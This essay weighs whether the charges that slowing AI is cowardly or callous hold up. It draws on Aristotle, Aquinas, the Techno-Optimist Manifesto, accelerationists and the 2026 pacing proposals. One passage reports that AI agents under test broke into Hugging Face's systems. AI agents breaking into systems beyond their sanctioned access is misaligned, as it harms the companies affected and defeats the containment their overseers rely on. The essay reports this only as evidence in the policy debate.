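# Is Slowing AI Cowardly or Callous? The Techno-Optimist Charges and the Replies

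## The two accusations and the virtues they appeal to

Some researchers, executives and campaigners want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that people will lose control of very capable systems or use them for mass harm. Their opponents say this is cowardly, because it shows a lack of nerve or ambition in the face of the most promising technology people have ever had. They also say it is callous, because sick and poor people would suffer and die while waiting for cures and wealth that faster AI could have brought them.

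Most of the accusers are techno-optimists, who hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow it. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is the best-known statement of this view. It praises courage and ambition and describes deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". A related movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Governments have their own reasons for speed. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because China would catch up.

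The people techno-optimists accuse want different things. Some want a pause, which would halt the training or release of more capable AI for a fixed or open-ended period. Others want pacing, which would only slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The main proposals are an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause, calls in 2025 for a treaty banning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task), and the pacing proposals of late 2026.

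Backers of slowing argue over these differences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a research group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then bargain hard for an international slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder and prefers pacing, but complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. An accusation that fits one of these people may well not fit the others.

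### Courage and the mean

"Cowardly" and "callous" describe faults of character. The classic account of such faults is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. It treats a virtue as a settled state of character that disposes someone to feel and choose well. In most matters, a person can go wrong by feeling or doing too much or too little, and the virtue lies somewhere between, in what Aristotle calls the mean.

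Aristotle's mean is "relative to us", which means that it depends on who is acting and in what circumstances, and need not be the midpoint between two extremes. Suppose ten pounds of food is too much for someone to eat and two pounds too little. The arithmetical middle is six, but a trainer will not order six pounds for every athlete, since that would be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. For a feeling such as fear, the mean is to feel it at the right times, about the right things, from the right motive and in the right way, as a person of practical wisdom would judge. On this account, the course Amodei describes as his company's "middle way" may be right, but a policy is not right merely because it lies between two others.

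Aristotle points out that nobody can commit theft or murder to the right degree, because the names already imply that the act is bad. He says the same of cowardly action. So anyone who calls delay a form of murder, or caution a form of cowardice, has already judged it to be wrong. They first need to ask how much fear and how much delay this danger warrants, which are questions of degree.

Aristotle discusses courage fully in Book III, where he ties it to two feelings, fear and confidence. The brave person fears and faces the right things, from the right motive, in the right way and at the right time, and his confidence is right in the same respects. The coward fears too much. He may fear things that are not terrible, or fear real dangers in the wrong way or at the wrong time. He also lacks confidence, which makes him "a despairing sort of person". The rash man is too confident about things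 that really are terrible. Aristotle also describes a person who fears nothing, not even earthquakes or waves. Greek had no name for such a person, and Aristotle suspects he would be mad or numb.

The brave man in Aristotle's account is often afraid. Aristotle thinks it right to fear some evils, such as disgrace, and shameful not to. He also allows that some terrors are beyond human strength, so that every sensible person fears them. A supporter of pausing would say that a superintelligence nobody can control plainly belongs among these, while many techno-optimists would say that the danger is imaginary. Aristotle's definition of courage doesn't settle whether the danger is real, but it implies that if it is, nobody is at fault for fearing it.

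Aristotle also says that rash men are eager for danger beforehand but draw back once they are in it, while brave men are quiet beforehand and keen when it comes. He thinks the rash man is partly pretending, and imitates the brave man where he can.

Five other things, he warns, pass for courage without being it:

- Citizen-soldiers hold the line because the law would punish them and their neighbours would reproach them if they ran.
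- Professional soldiers have seen enough false alarms to stay calm, but they are the first to flee when the odds turn.
- Angry men rush forward as wounded animals do.
- Sanguine people are confident only because they have won often before.
- Some people simply do not know what they are facing.

Aristotle ranks the citizen's courage closest to true courage because it comes from a sense of shame and a desire for honour. But a taunt of cowardice could produce it, and such taunts are common in the debate over AI. Someone who is calm about AI because earlier alarms about technology came to nothing may, like the veteran, know which alarms are empty, or may, like the lucky winner, only have had good fortune so far.

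Aristotle restricts courage to facing death in battle, which he thinks the noblest kind of danger, because death at sea or from disease gives no scope for prowess. A translator's note to a teaching edition of Book III, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, includes a question for students about whether that limit still makes sense. Anyone who applies the word to AI policy has to assume that it doesn't. But this wider use leaves out part of Aristotle's example, in which the soldier faces the danger himself. People on either side of the debate over the speed of AI mostly run the same risks as everyone else, and the choice they press for affects everyone else too.

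### What makes fear a fault

In the thirteenth century the theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted much of this account in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947) and made parts of it more exact. In the section, or "question", called *Of Fear*, he starts from the claim that all fear arises from love, since people fear only what threatens something they love. He considers a fear wrong when it goes against reason's ranking of goods and evils. Some goods are worth seeking even if that means enduring certain evils, and fear is a vice when it makes someone give up such a good to avoid an evil he ought to endure. It is not a vice to fear an evil that he cannot withstand and would gain nothing by enduring.

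Aquinas gives the example of a man who hands something over to a robber because he fears for his life. The man has ranked the evils correctly, since death is worse than the loss of goods. Someone who runs from a smaller evil and so falls into a greater one doesn't have this excuse, though Aquinas considers him a little less guilty because frightened people act less freely.

Under Aquinas's test, nobody can call supporters of slowing AI cowardly without first comparing the evil of delayed medicine with that of catastrophe. Supporters think catastrophe is the greater evil, and their fear is in order if they are right. Techno-optimists either think the catastrophe is too unlikely to outweigh the delay in medicine or don't believe in it at all. If they are right, the fear is a vice in Aquinas's sense.

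Aquinas also examines the opposite faults. In New Advent's *Question 126. Fearlessness*, an English text of 1920, he says a person may lack fear because he loves his life and its goods less than he should, is too proud to believe that harm could reach him, or is too dull to see it coming. Aquinas excuses dullness that the person can't help. Daring is a separate vice, an excess of boldness rather than a lack of fear, and a daring man may be frightened once the danger arrives. The question *Of Daring* takes up the objection, which any accelerationist might raise, that acting quickly is good. Aquinas agrees if the person has taken counsel first, but calls it rash to want to act quickly before then. He therefore doesn't object to speed itself, and an AI company that moved fast after careful testing would not be rash in his sense.

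### The servant who buried the money

Lack of ambition is a different fault. In Book IV, Aristotle describes a virtue he calls greatness of soul, which W. D. Ross translates as "pride". The great-souled person rightly thinks himself worthy of great things, while the vain person is wrong to think so. The opposite of the vain person is someone who thinks himself worthy of less than he is, whether his real worth is large or small. Ross calls him "unduly humble", and the older English word for his fault is pusillanimity, from the Latin for a small soul. Aristotle does not think such people are wicked, but he says they rob themselves and hold back from noble undertakings because they think themselves unfit. He judges this fault to be more common than vanity, and worse.

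He also noticed that Greek had no word for the right amount of ambition, so people sometimes praised the ambitious man and sometimes the unambitious one, and those at each extreme claimed the unnamed middle for themselves. In English, too, "ambitious" can be a compliment or a warning, and someone who calls an AI programme ambitious may not have made clear which they mean.

Aquinas defines pusillanimity more sharply. He thinks everything has a natural inclination to act in proportion to its power, and that pusillanimity goes against this by refusing to try what one can do, just as presumption does by trying to do more than one can. He illustrates it with a Gospel parable in which a master leaves money with his servants. Two of them trade with it and double it, but a third is afraid, buries his share and later returns it intact, and the master punishes him. The story closely resembles the techno-optimist's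 complaint, because the servant is punished for what he could have done with the money and didn't, even though he stole and lost nothing.

Aquinas traces pusillanimity to ignorance of one's own abilities, often because one is too lazy to consider them, and to fear of failing at something one falsely believes is beyond one's ability. If the task really is beyond the person, refusing it is no fault, and attempting it would be presumption. So slowing AI is pusillanimous only if people can now build very powerful AI and keep it under control. Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and expects the work to need many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, the parable doesn't apply, because the servant was able to trade and people don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe.

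Aquinas also leaves room for hesitation. He quotes Pope Gregory the Great on Moses, who at first declined to lead his people. Gregory thought Moses might have been proud if he had accepted without misgiving, and also if he had refused his creator's command. Moses avoided both kinds of pride because he hesitated without being obstinate. A divine command is very different from a policy on computing power, but the case illustrates the difference between holding back for a while and refusing for good, which is roughly the difference between a temporary pause and a permanent ban.

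Aquinas also says explicitly that the fear behind pusillanimity need not be fear of death, so pusillanimity need not, for that reason, be the opposite of fortitude, his word for courage. The plan at the start of *Fortitude* also separates the two. It lists fear, fearlessness and daring as the vices opposed to fortitude, and places pusillanimity later, among the questions on fortitude's parts, where Aquinas opposes it to magnanimity, or greatness of soul.

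### Four doctors decline

The debate over AI confuses three faults that are easier to tell apart in a smaller case, which are too much fear, too little ambition and too little compassion. Suppose a town asks its doctors to open a free evening clinic for people who cannot pay, and four of them decline. The first has wanted such a clinic for years and grieves for the patients, but she dreads a lawsuit that her own lawyer thinks very unlikely. She is timid. The second is not afraid, and he pities the patients too, but he assumes that founding clinics is for more important people, although he once ran a larger one. He is pusillanimous. The third is bold enough to be opening a chain of cosmetic surgeries, but she does not care at all about the untreated people a mile away. She is callous. The fourth has none of these faults. He declined because he inspected the building and found the wiring unsafe,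 and he will start work once an electrician has fixed it.

So neither courage nor greatness of soul covers compassion. Aristotle lists pity among the feelings a person can have too much or too little of, and callousness fits there, as a failure to be moved by other people's suffering when one's own choices affect it. Aquinas links small ambition to this third failing. He says the fainthearted man injures nobody directly but leaves undone what might have helped others, and he again quotes Gregory, who says that people who shrink from preaching are guilty in proportion to the good they might have done. By that measure, the servant who buried the money could have deprived many people of a great deal, even if he pitied them all.

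Each accusation needs different evidence. To show that supporters of slowing AI are timid, a critic must show that they fear AI more than the danger warrants. To show that they are pusillanimous, the critic must show that they could safely do what they decline to do. To show that they are callous, the critic must show that they gave no weight to the patients who would die waiting. Those deaths alone don't prove callousness, since going faster might kill people too. Showing callousness will be difficult in some cases, such as Amodei's. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he still argues for slowing down.

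The public debate rarely uses the word "pusillanimity". It is an analyst's label for something that the participants put in other words. Andreessen writes of ambition and greatness, and Fortune (2023) summed up his complaint as being about a society "trapped in a defensive crouch". The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sets a "fearful industry" against "fearless governments", which in Aquinas's vocabulary would insult both. China's foreign ministry, as TechRadar reported, spoke of "fearmongering". That is another charge again, because a fearmonger spreads fear and need not feel any. (Decision theorists also use "timidity" in a technical sense, for theories that let someone pass up an arbitrarily large gain in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning one; the word carries no judgement of character there.)

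### A bad motive and a wrong policy

Suppose the doctor who dreaded the lawsuit never looked at the wiring. She is timid and kept the clinic shut for a bad reason, but it was still the right decision because the building is unsafe. A braver and kinder doctor might have opened the clinic that week, and it might have burned down with patients inside.

Aristotle distinguishes doing what a just person would do from being just. Someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or because another person told him what to say, without being a grammarian. Similarly, to be just, a person must know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Aristotle also thinks people are blamed for being disposed to feel fear badly, not for merely feeling it. Since a vice lies in how someone feels, reasons and chooses, a policy can't have one. A cautious policy can therefore be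 right even if a coward backs it, and a policy of moving fast can be wrong even if its supporters are brave and full of pity for the sick.

People can also support the same policy from opposite motives. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", Venkatesh Rao (2026) supports slowing down for the sake of speed, not out of timidity. Trump's stated reason for refusing to slow down was the lead over China rather than concern for the sick and the poor.

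A techno-optimist can fairly answer some of this. Aristotle also says that people call an act just when it is the sort of act a just person would do. By analogy, a policy is cowardly if it is the sort of policy only a coward would choose, whatever its actual backers feel. This is a legitimate use of the word, but the techno-optimist must then show that a brave and well-informed person would choose differently. That choice depends on how large the danger is and how much good would be lost by delaying.

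Motives affect what happens later. A regulator who slows AI because the tests are not finished will presumably let it go ahead when they are, but one who slows it out of deep-seated fear may never find a test good enough. A company that hurries because of vanity may not stop when a test fails. So anyone deciding who should hold the power to slow AI or speed it up has good reason to ask about character, even though the answer won't show whether slowing down is right today.

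## The charge that slowing AI is cowardly or lacks ambition

Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as a creed, in short lines that mostly begin "We believe". Much of it concerns character. He believes in bravery and courage, in "ambition, aggression, persistence, relentlessness", and in risk and leaps into the unknown. He calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do. He uses the Greek words *eudaimonia* and *arete*, which he renders as flourishing through excellence. He approves of pride and confidence "when earned", much as Aristotle approved of the man who rightly thinks himself worthy of great things.

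Marc Andreessen attributes fear to the other side. He writes that techno-optimists are not "primitives, cowering in fear of the lightning bolt", because the lightning now works for them. He thinks a "mass demoralization campaign" has been turning society against technology for sixty years, under names that include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and "anti-ambition".

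Andreessen insists that these enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but he also thinks the people who hold them suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering resentment that distorts what someone values. He wants techno-optimists to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. This makes it easy to treat a worry about AI as a symptom of resentment without asking whether it is correct. Andreessen says that people will always be the masters of technology, but he doesn't discuss how they might lose control of it.

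He is harshest about the precautionary principle, a family of rules that restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. He calls it deeply immoral, says it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire, and claims that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. Historians more often trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. A strict rule against anything not yet proved safe would have ruled out fire. The milder rule in the 1992 Rio Declaration might have allowed it, because it says only that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

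Still, there is a good point behind the attack, which is that anyone who defends slowing AI has to count the dangers people already live with. People who refused fire would have gone on dying of cold and bad food, and they would have been less able to cope with the next hard winter.

### The Last Man and the Futurists

The manifesto's longest quotation comes from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* and describes the Last Man. He is comfortable, wants what everyone else wants, and treats work as a pastime, taking care that it doesn't hurt him. He lives longer than anyone before him. He asks what love, creation, or a star is, and blinks. In Nietzsche's book, the crowd that hears this description begs to become Last Men.

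Nietzsche despises the Last Man for wanting so little. That fault is closer to what Aquinas calls pusillanimity than to cowardice, since the Last Man may judge every risk correctly.

Andreessen also paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place", according to which beauty exists only in struggle and technology must be a violent assault on the unknown. This is the founding manifesto of Futurism, published in 1909 by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom Andreessen lists among his "patron saints". Marinetti was writing about poetry, which Andreessen replaced with technology. Marinetti's text also glorified war, and he later supported Mussolini. This doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and he names authoritarianism among his enemies. But the Futurists admired danger for its own sake, while Aristotle's brave man faces it only for a worthy end. Someone who takes his idea of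 courage from Marinetti will be too quick to think people cowardly for asking what purpose the danger serves.

### Learning by doing

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022 with a half-joking Twitter announcement by Guillaume Verdon, who called himself Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, e/accs are dismayed that fellow technologists are so "timid and docile", and call advocates of caution "decels", short for decelerationists. The essay points out that the people behind earlier inventions usually fought restrictions on them, as programmers fought American export controls on cryptography. Many people who build AI, by contrast, asked for restraint before it had done demonstrable harm. E/accs see this as a loss of nerve, but we would also expect it if the builders had seen something that worried them.

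The movement also argues for speed on the grounds that people learn what a technology does, and how to make it safe, mainly by building and using it. Engineers learned to make steam boilers safe by running them and studying the ones that burst. A pause would stop this learning. The founders of e/acc say they support alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and one of them calls it "reliability engineering". They object to letting fear guide the work.

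Learning by doing works when failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to study. When a boiler bursts, it kills the people nearby, but others can examine the wreckage. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone would be able to investigate its first serious failure. Supporters of pacing can also use the learning-by-doing argument, since a slower pace gives engineers time to learn from one system before they build the next.

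The philosopher Max More anticipated much of this in 2004, when he proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. More wanted people to protect the freedom to innovate, judge risks by science rather than popular perception, and count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. He also wanted any restriction to be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. By that last rule, a slowdown could be justified if the danger from AI were likely and large enough.

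### The charge in politics

Vice President J. D. Vance made the charge at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he complains that conferences on new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and warns that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his remark that nobody will win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

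Vance closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and countries that held back from AI would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". So Vance was arguing about emphasis, and he didn't say how much caution would be right. The comparison also only works if someone controls AI, and people who worry about losing control of it fear that no one will.

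The investor Peter Thiel, who backed Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, has a darker version of the complaint. In a series of lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued in the language of Christian prophecy that fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. The Antichrist he described would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world, and frightened people would accept a world government that promised them peace and safety. In September 2026, *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, made a similar complaint in secular terms, accusing supporters of pacing of wanting "a U.N. for AI".

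Thiel's worry deserves an answer from anyone who wants a global ban, because enforcing one would take a great deal of power. It is a weaker objection to outside testing of a few large companies. It also doesn't support the charge of cowardice, because Thiel himself asks people to give up some protection now for fear of a speculative catastrophe, world tyranny. In Aquinas's terms, Thiel and the supporters of a treaty are both afraid, but they disagree about which evil is worse.

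Donald Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei. The New Indian Express quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Like Andreessen, Trump appeals to strength, but he means the president's own, and he didn't explain how it would restrain a machine. In the same week, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, he called the whole thing a conspiracy. Vance had accused the cautious of worrying too much in his Paris remarks, but he now suspected that some of them were less worried than they seemed. The Dossier reports that he asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them.

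### The argument in steps

None of these speakers sets out the whole argument, but their complaints fit together:

1. People gain great goods only by accepting serious risks.
2. People habitually exaggerate the dangers of new technology.
3. Institutions reward those who avoid blame, and people get blamed for harm that others can see, and seldom for benefits that never arrive.
4. So people would demand a slowdown of a technology as new and powerful as AI even if the danger were small.
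5. So the demand to slow AI expresses fear and not judgement.

Supporters of slowing AI can agree that great benefits require taking risks. Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, so he has accepted some risk. But accepting that risk is necessary leaves open how much to take and when. A surgeon who accepts the risk of operating, for example, may still wait for the blood tests.

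The evidence that AI's dangers are exaggerated is a list of past false alarms. In an article for Blaze Media (2026), James Czerniawski, who works on technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, recalls that OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, when Amodei was its research director. Andreessen would add the fear of nuclear power. These cases are a good reason to examine the next warning closely, but how much they should lower anyone's estimate of the danger depends on whether AI resembles them. The historical record also can't show a warning of human extinction proving true, because nobody would have survived to record it.

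Critics of regulators have a strong point about blame. *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, observes that harm done by AI makes headlines, while a drug discovered three years late is never reported as a victim of regulation. An official who understands this will prefer delay, even when delay does more damage.

But it explains much less about the heads of AI companies who have called for a slower pace. They make money by releasing models, and their investors reward speed. The same columnist notes that two days after endorsing Amodei's call, Musk announced the next several versions of his model, and Altman announced a series of launches. The columnist doesn't conclude that they were lying, since each may want a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone. Still, if incentives shape opinion inside these companies, they should push it towards optimism.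 So a warning from inside is harder to attribute to blame avoidance than a warning from a regulator.

### From "they are afraid" to "they are wrong"

Supporters of slowing AI could be right even if they are afraid and would not have reached their view without the fear, like the timid doctor whose clinic really did have unsafe wiring. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief only because of how a person came to hold it.

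A careful techno-optimist can avoid this fallacy by granting that people's fear doesn't change how dangerous AI is. He can still argue that their warnings are almost worthless as evidence, because frightened people would have given them whether or not the danger was real.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are gravely dangerous. People raise the alarm about 45 of the dangerous ones, but also about 760 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 805 alarms are then true, or about 5.6 per cent. The chance of grave danger was already 5 per cent before any alarm, so an alarm adds almost no information. If people had raised the alarm about only 95 of the harmless technologies, 45 of 140 alarms would be true, or about 32 per cent, and an alarm would be worth heeding.

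This is the techno-optimist's best answer, and it is right that the case for slowing down should rest on evidence that doesn't depend on how afraid people are. But it doesn't prove enough to support the charge of cowardice. Even in the version where the alarms are almost worthless, about one in eighteen of the technologies that set them off is gravely dangerous. If "gravely" means that the technology might kill most people, one in eighteen is an alarming number. The argument gives us reason to raise our estimate of the danger only a little after a warning, but no reason to lower it.

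It also applies only to warnings that people take on trust. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone can examine what happened without asking how frightened the investigators were, and Czerniawski does. He grants that AI poses real risks and that such incidents demand serious investigation. He thinks they justify specific repairs, such as better isolated test environments and closer monitoring, but not slowing the whole industry. He may be wrong, since repairs that work on today's systems may not contain more capable ones. But his case concerns the incidents, and he rightly says that a researcher's résumé and political connections can't settle the question.

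The psychologist Steven Pinker also questions the danger itself. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as saying that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. If Pinker is right, some of the fear of AI is excessive, which would partly support the case against slowing. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually surpass humans.

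A techno-optimist who discounts warnings about AI because of the temperament of the people giving them must also discount reassurances on the same grounds. Aristotle's sanguine man, who is calm because he has won before, judges danger no more reliably than a coward does. Start-ups tend to attract confident founders and investors, many of whom would be optimistic about AI whether or not it was dangerous.

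### The loss in standing still

The charge of lacking ambition can be made even if nobody is afraid. The argument is that a society can judge the dangers soberly, choose safety, and still lose something that safety doesn't make up for. Andreessen imagines fifty billion people or more and settlements on other planets, and he would consider giving this up a disaster even if nobody suffered. He adds that without growth people fight over what already exists, so a stagnant society wouldn't stay safe for long.

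Thiel made a related distinction in *Zero to One* (2014), which The New Atlantis discusses. An indefinite optimist expects the future to be better but has no idea how, while a definite optimist pictures a specific future and works to bring it about. Thiel thought Silicon Valley had slid into indefinite optimism, with its companies copying one another's apps and calling it progress. Many e/accs feel the same contempt for people who settle for a comfortable job at a large technology company.

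This is a stronger position than the taunt of cowardice because it could hold even if AI turned out to be fairly dangerous. Explorers and test pilots faced serious danger, and few people think they should have stayed at home. The position also reflects something true about what people value, since hardly anyone would choose the Last Man's life for their children, however long it lasted.

The force of this charge depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A delay of six months, or even several years, would not turn anyone into a Last Man. Rao supports pacing for the sake of speed, so he hardly lacks ambition. A techno-optimist will reply that temporary controls tend to become permanent, and Czerniawski warns of "indefinite restrictions". That is a fair reason to want an expiry date, and a stronger objection to an open-ended ban than to pacing.

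The ideal of greatness also assumes that people stay in charge. Andreessen wants people to be conquerors and "masters of technology", which they could not be if they lost control of AI. Even if AI stayed obedient, machines might make the discoveries while people lived on the proceeds. People could then come to resemble the Last Man, for whom work is a pastime. Andreessen partly recognizes this danger, since he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals". He expects AI to create more human work, but if he is wrong, faster AI could produce the society he fears.

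Thiel's distinction can also support the case against haste. Someone who keeps working towards superintelligence without a worked-out plan for controlling it, trusting that things will turn out well, is an indefinite optimist. A researcher who wants several years to carry out a safety plan is closer to a definite optimist.

### Accelerationists who accept the risk

Some people who want faster AI think that it could well kill everyone. Commenting on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay on the AI race, Adam Kaufman points out that some people would happily take a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse even a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia. The two groups could agree on every fact, and neither need be misjudging the danger, so calling those who refuse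 timid only expresses a different attitude to risk.

Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, agrees in the same discussion that his disagreements often come down to values. One is over how much it matters if slower AI delays life-saving medicine, and another is over what counts as losing. Barnett says he doesn't particularly favour humans over AI systems in the distant future, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems would probably matter morally. He therefore wouldn't consider a future that belonged to AI a total loss. Most people who want to slow AI would strongly disagree, for reasons that have nothing to do with bravery.

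Another commenter doubts that such people are typical and thinks most accelerationists consider the risk low. He adds that some who see a serious risk are racing ahead anyway because they expect a worse future if an adversary builds superintelligence first. If so, they also act from fear, though they fear a rival country more than AI. Trump's warning that doubts about AI could help China appeals to the same fear. A critic who rejects the case for slowing AI because it rests on fear would have to reject this case for racing too.

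### Who stands to gain

Most of the people who make the charge have something to gain from it. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI and other technology companies, and in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Masnick (2026) recalls in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that the two men backed Trump's campaign in the summer of 2024. He finds their concern for small companies hollow, because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest. Vance and Trump have promised growth and an American lead over China, and a slowdown would put both at risk. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, though he admits that well-funded groups promote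 the warnings too.

The accusers say much the same of Amodei. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the government into adopting rules that would suit Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks, including his prediction that federal testing would leave companies queuing for approval of their models as drivers queue for a licence. Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but said that companies were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence.

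Critics pressed this charge through the autumn of 2026. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that large companies can afford audits and new ones can't. It also points to family and funding ties between Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI systems and says it takes no money from AI companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (December 2026) notes that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

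The charges of cowardice and greed are hard to combine, because a coward really is afraid, while a schemer who wants rules to keep out competitors may only be pretending. Andreessen offered an answer in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an old comparison with Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited from it. He thinks the campaign to restrict AI includes both kinds of people. That is coherent, but it means a critic must say which people he accuses of which fault. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from regulation doesn't show that Jacob Coxon was a schemer when he resigned from the company and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

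Amodei's interests are also mixed. According to Hot Air, he says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, presumably at some loss to the company. The rules he wants would cover frontier models, so they would apply to his own company from the start. They could also protect it later from newcomers trying to catch up.

A conflict of interest also doesn't show which policy is right. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Amodei as Sacks is, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. But while Sacks wants less regulation, Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race. Karpf concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and that outside monitors will achieve little without serious government penalties.

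Andreessen is in a weak position to object to self-interest in general, since his own arguments imply that selfish motives can do a great deal of good. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher who feeds people for his own profit, and argues that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He objects specifically to companies that use the state to shut out rivals, and that objection is serious. It matters for how the rules are written, including whether small developers should be exempt and who should pay the evaluators. It is also a reason to trust Amodei's word less, and Andreessen's too. But the two men's investments are not evidence of whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

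## The charge that slowing AI fails the sick and the poor

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", by which he seems to mean any slowing, however short and for whatever reason. He calls it "a form of murder" when deaths were "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing". According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, the causes of death he thinks AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

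Journalists replied quickly. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* complained that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology and the argument is over who decides how to use it. Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he thought about the lives AI might end. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* pointed out that he doesn't call deaths caused by a lack of oversight murder. This last objection is the strongest, because if a regulator who holds back a life-saving system is a murderer, so is a company that rushes out a lethal one, and the accusation no longer favours speed.

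But the insult reflects a real worry that some people now alive will die because a cure came late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this worry much more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom spent years warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and hasn't taken that back, but in this working paper he asks when it would be best to launch it. He adopts the person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist.

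Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that refusing to build superintelligence, unlike refusing to play roulette, doesn't keep people safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone else now alive will die within decades. He adds that other new technologies also threaten whole societies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

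He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but would give the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

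So the comparison doesn't automatically support operating today. People who want to slow AI can say they are waiting for the better surgeon. Bostrom agrees that waiting can be right, though in his numerical models the best wait is usually short.

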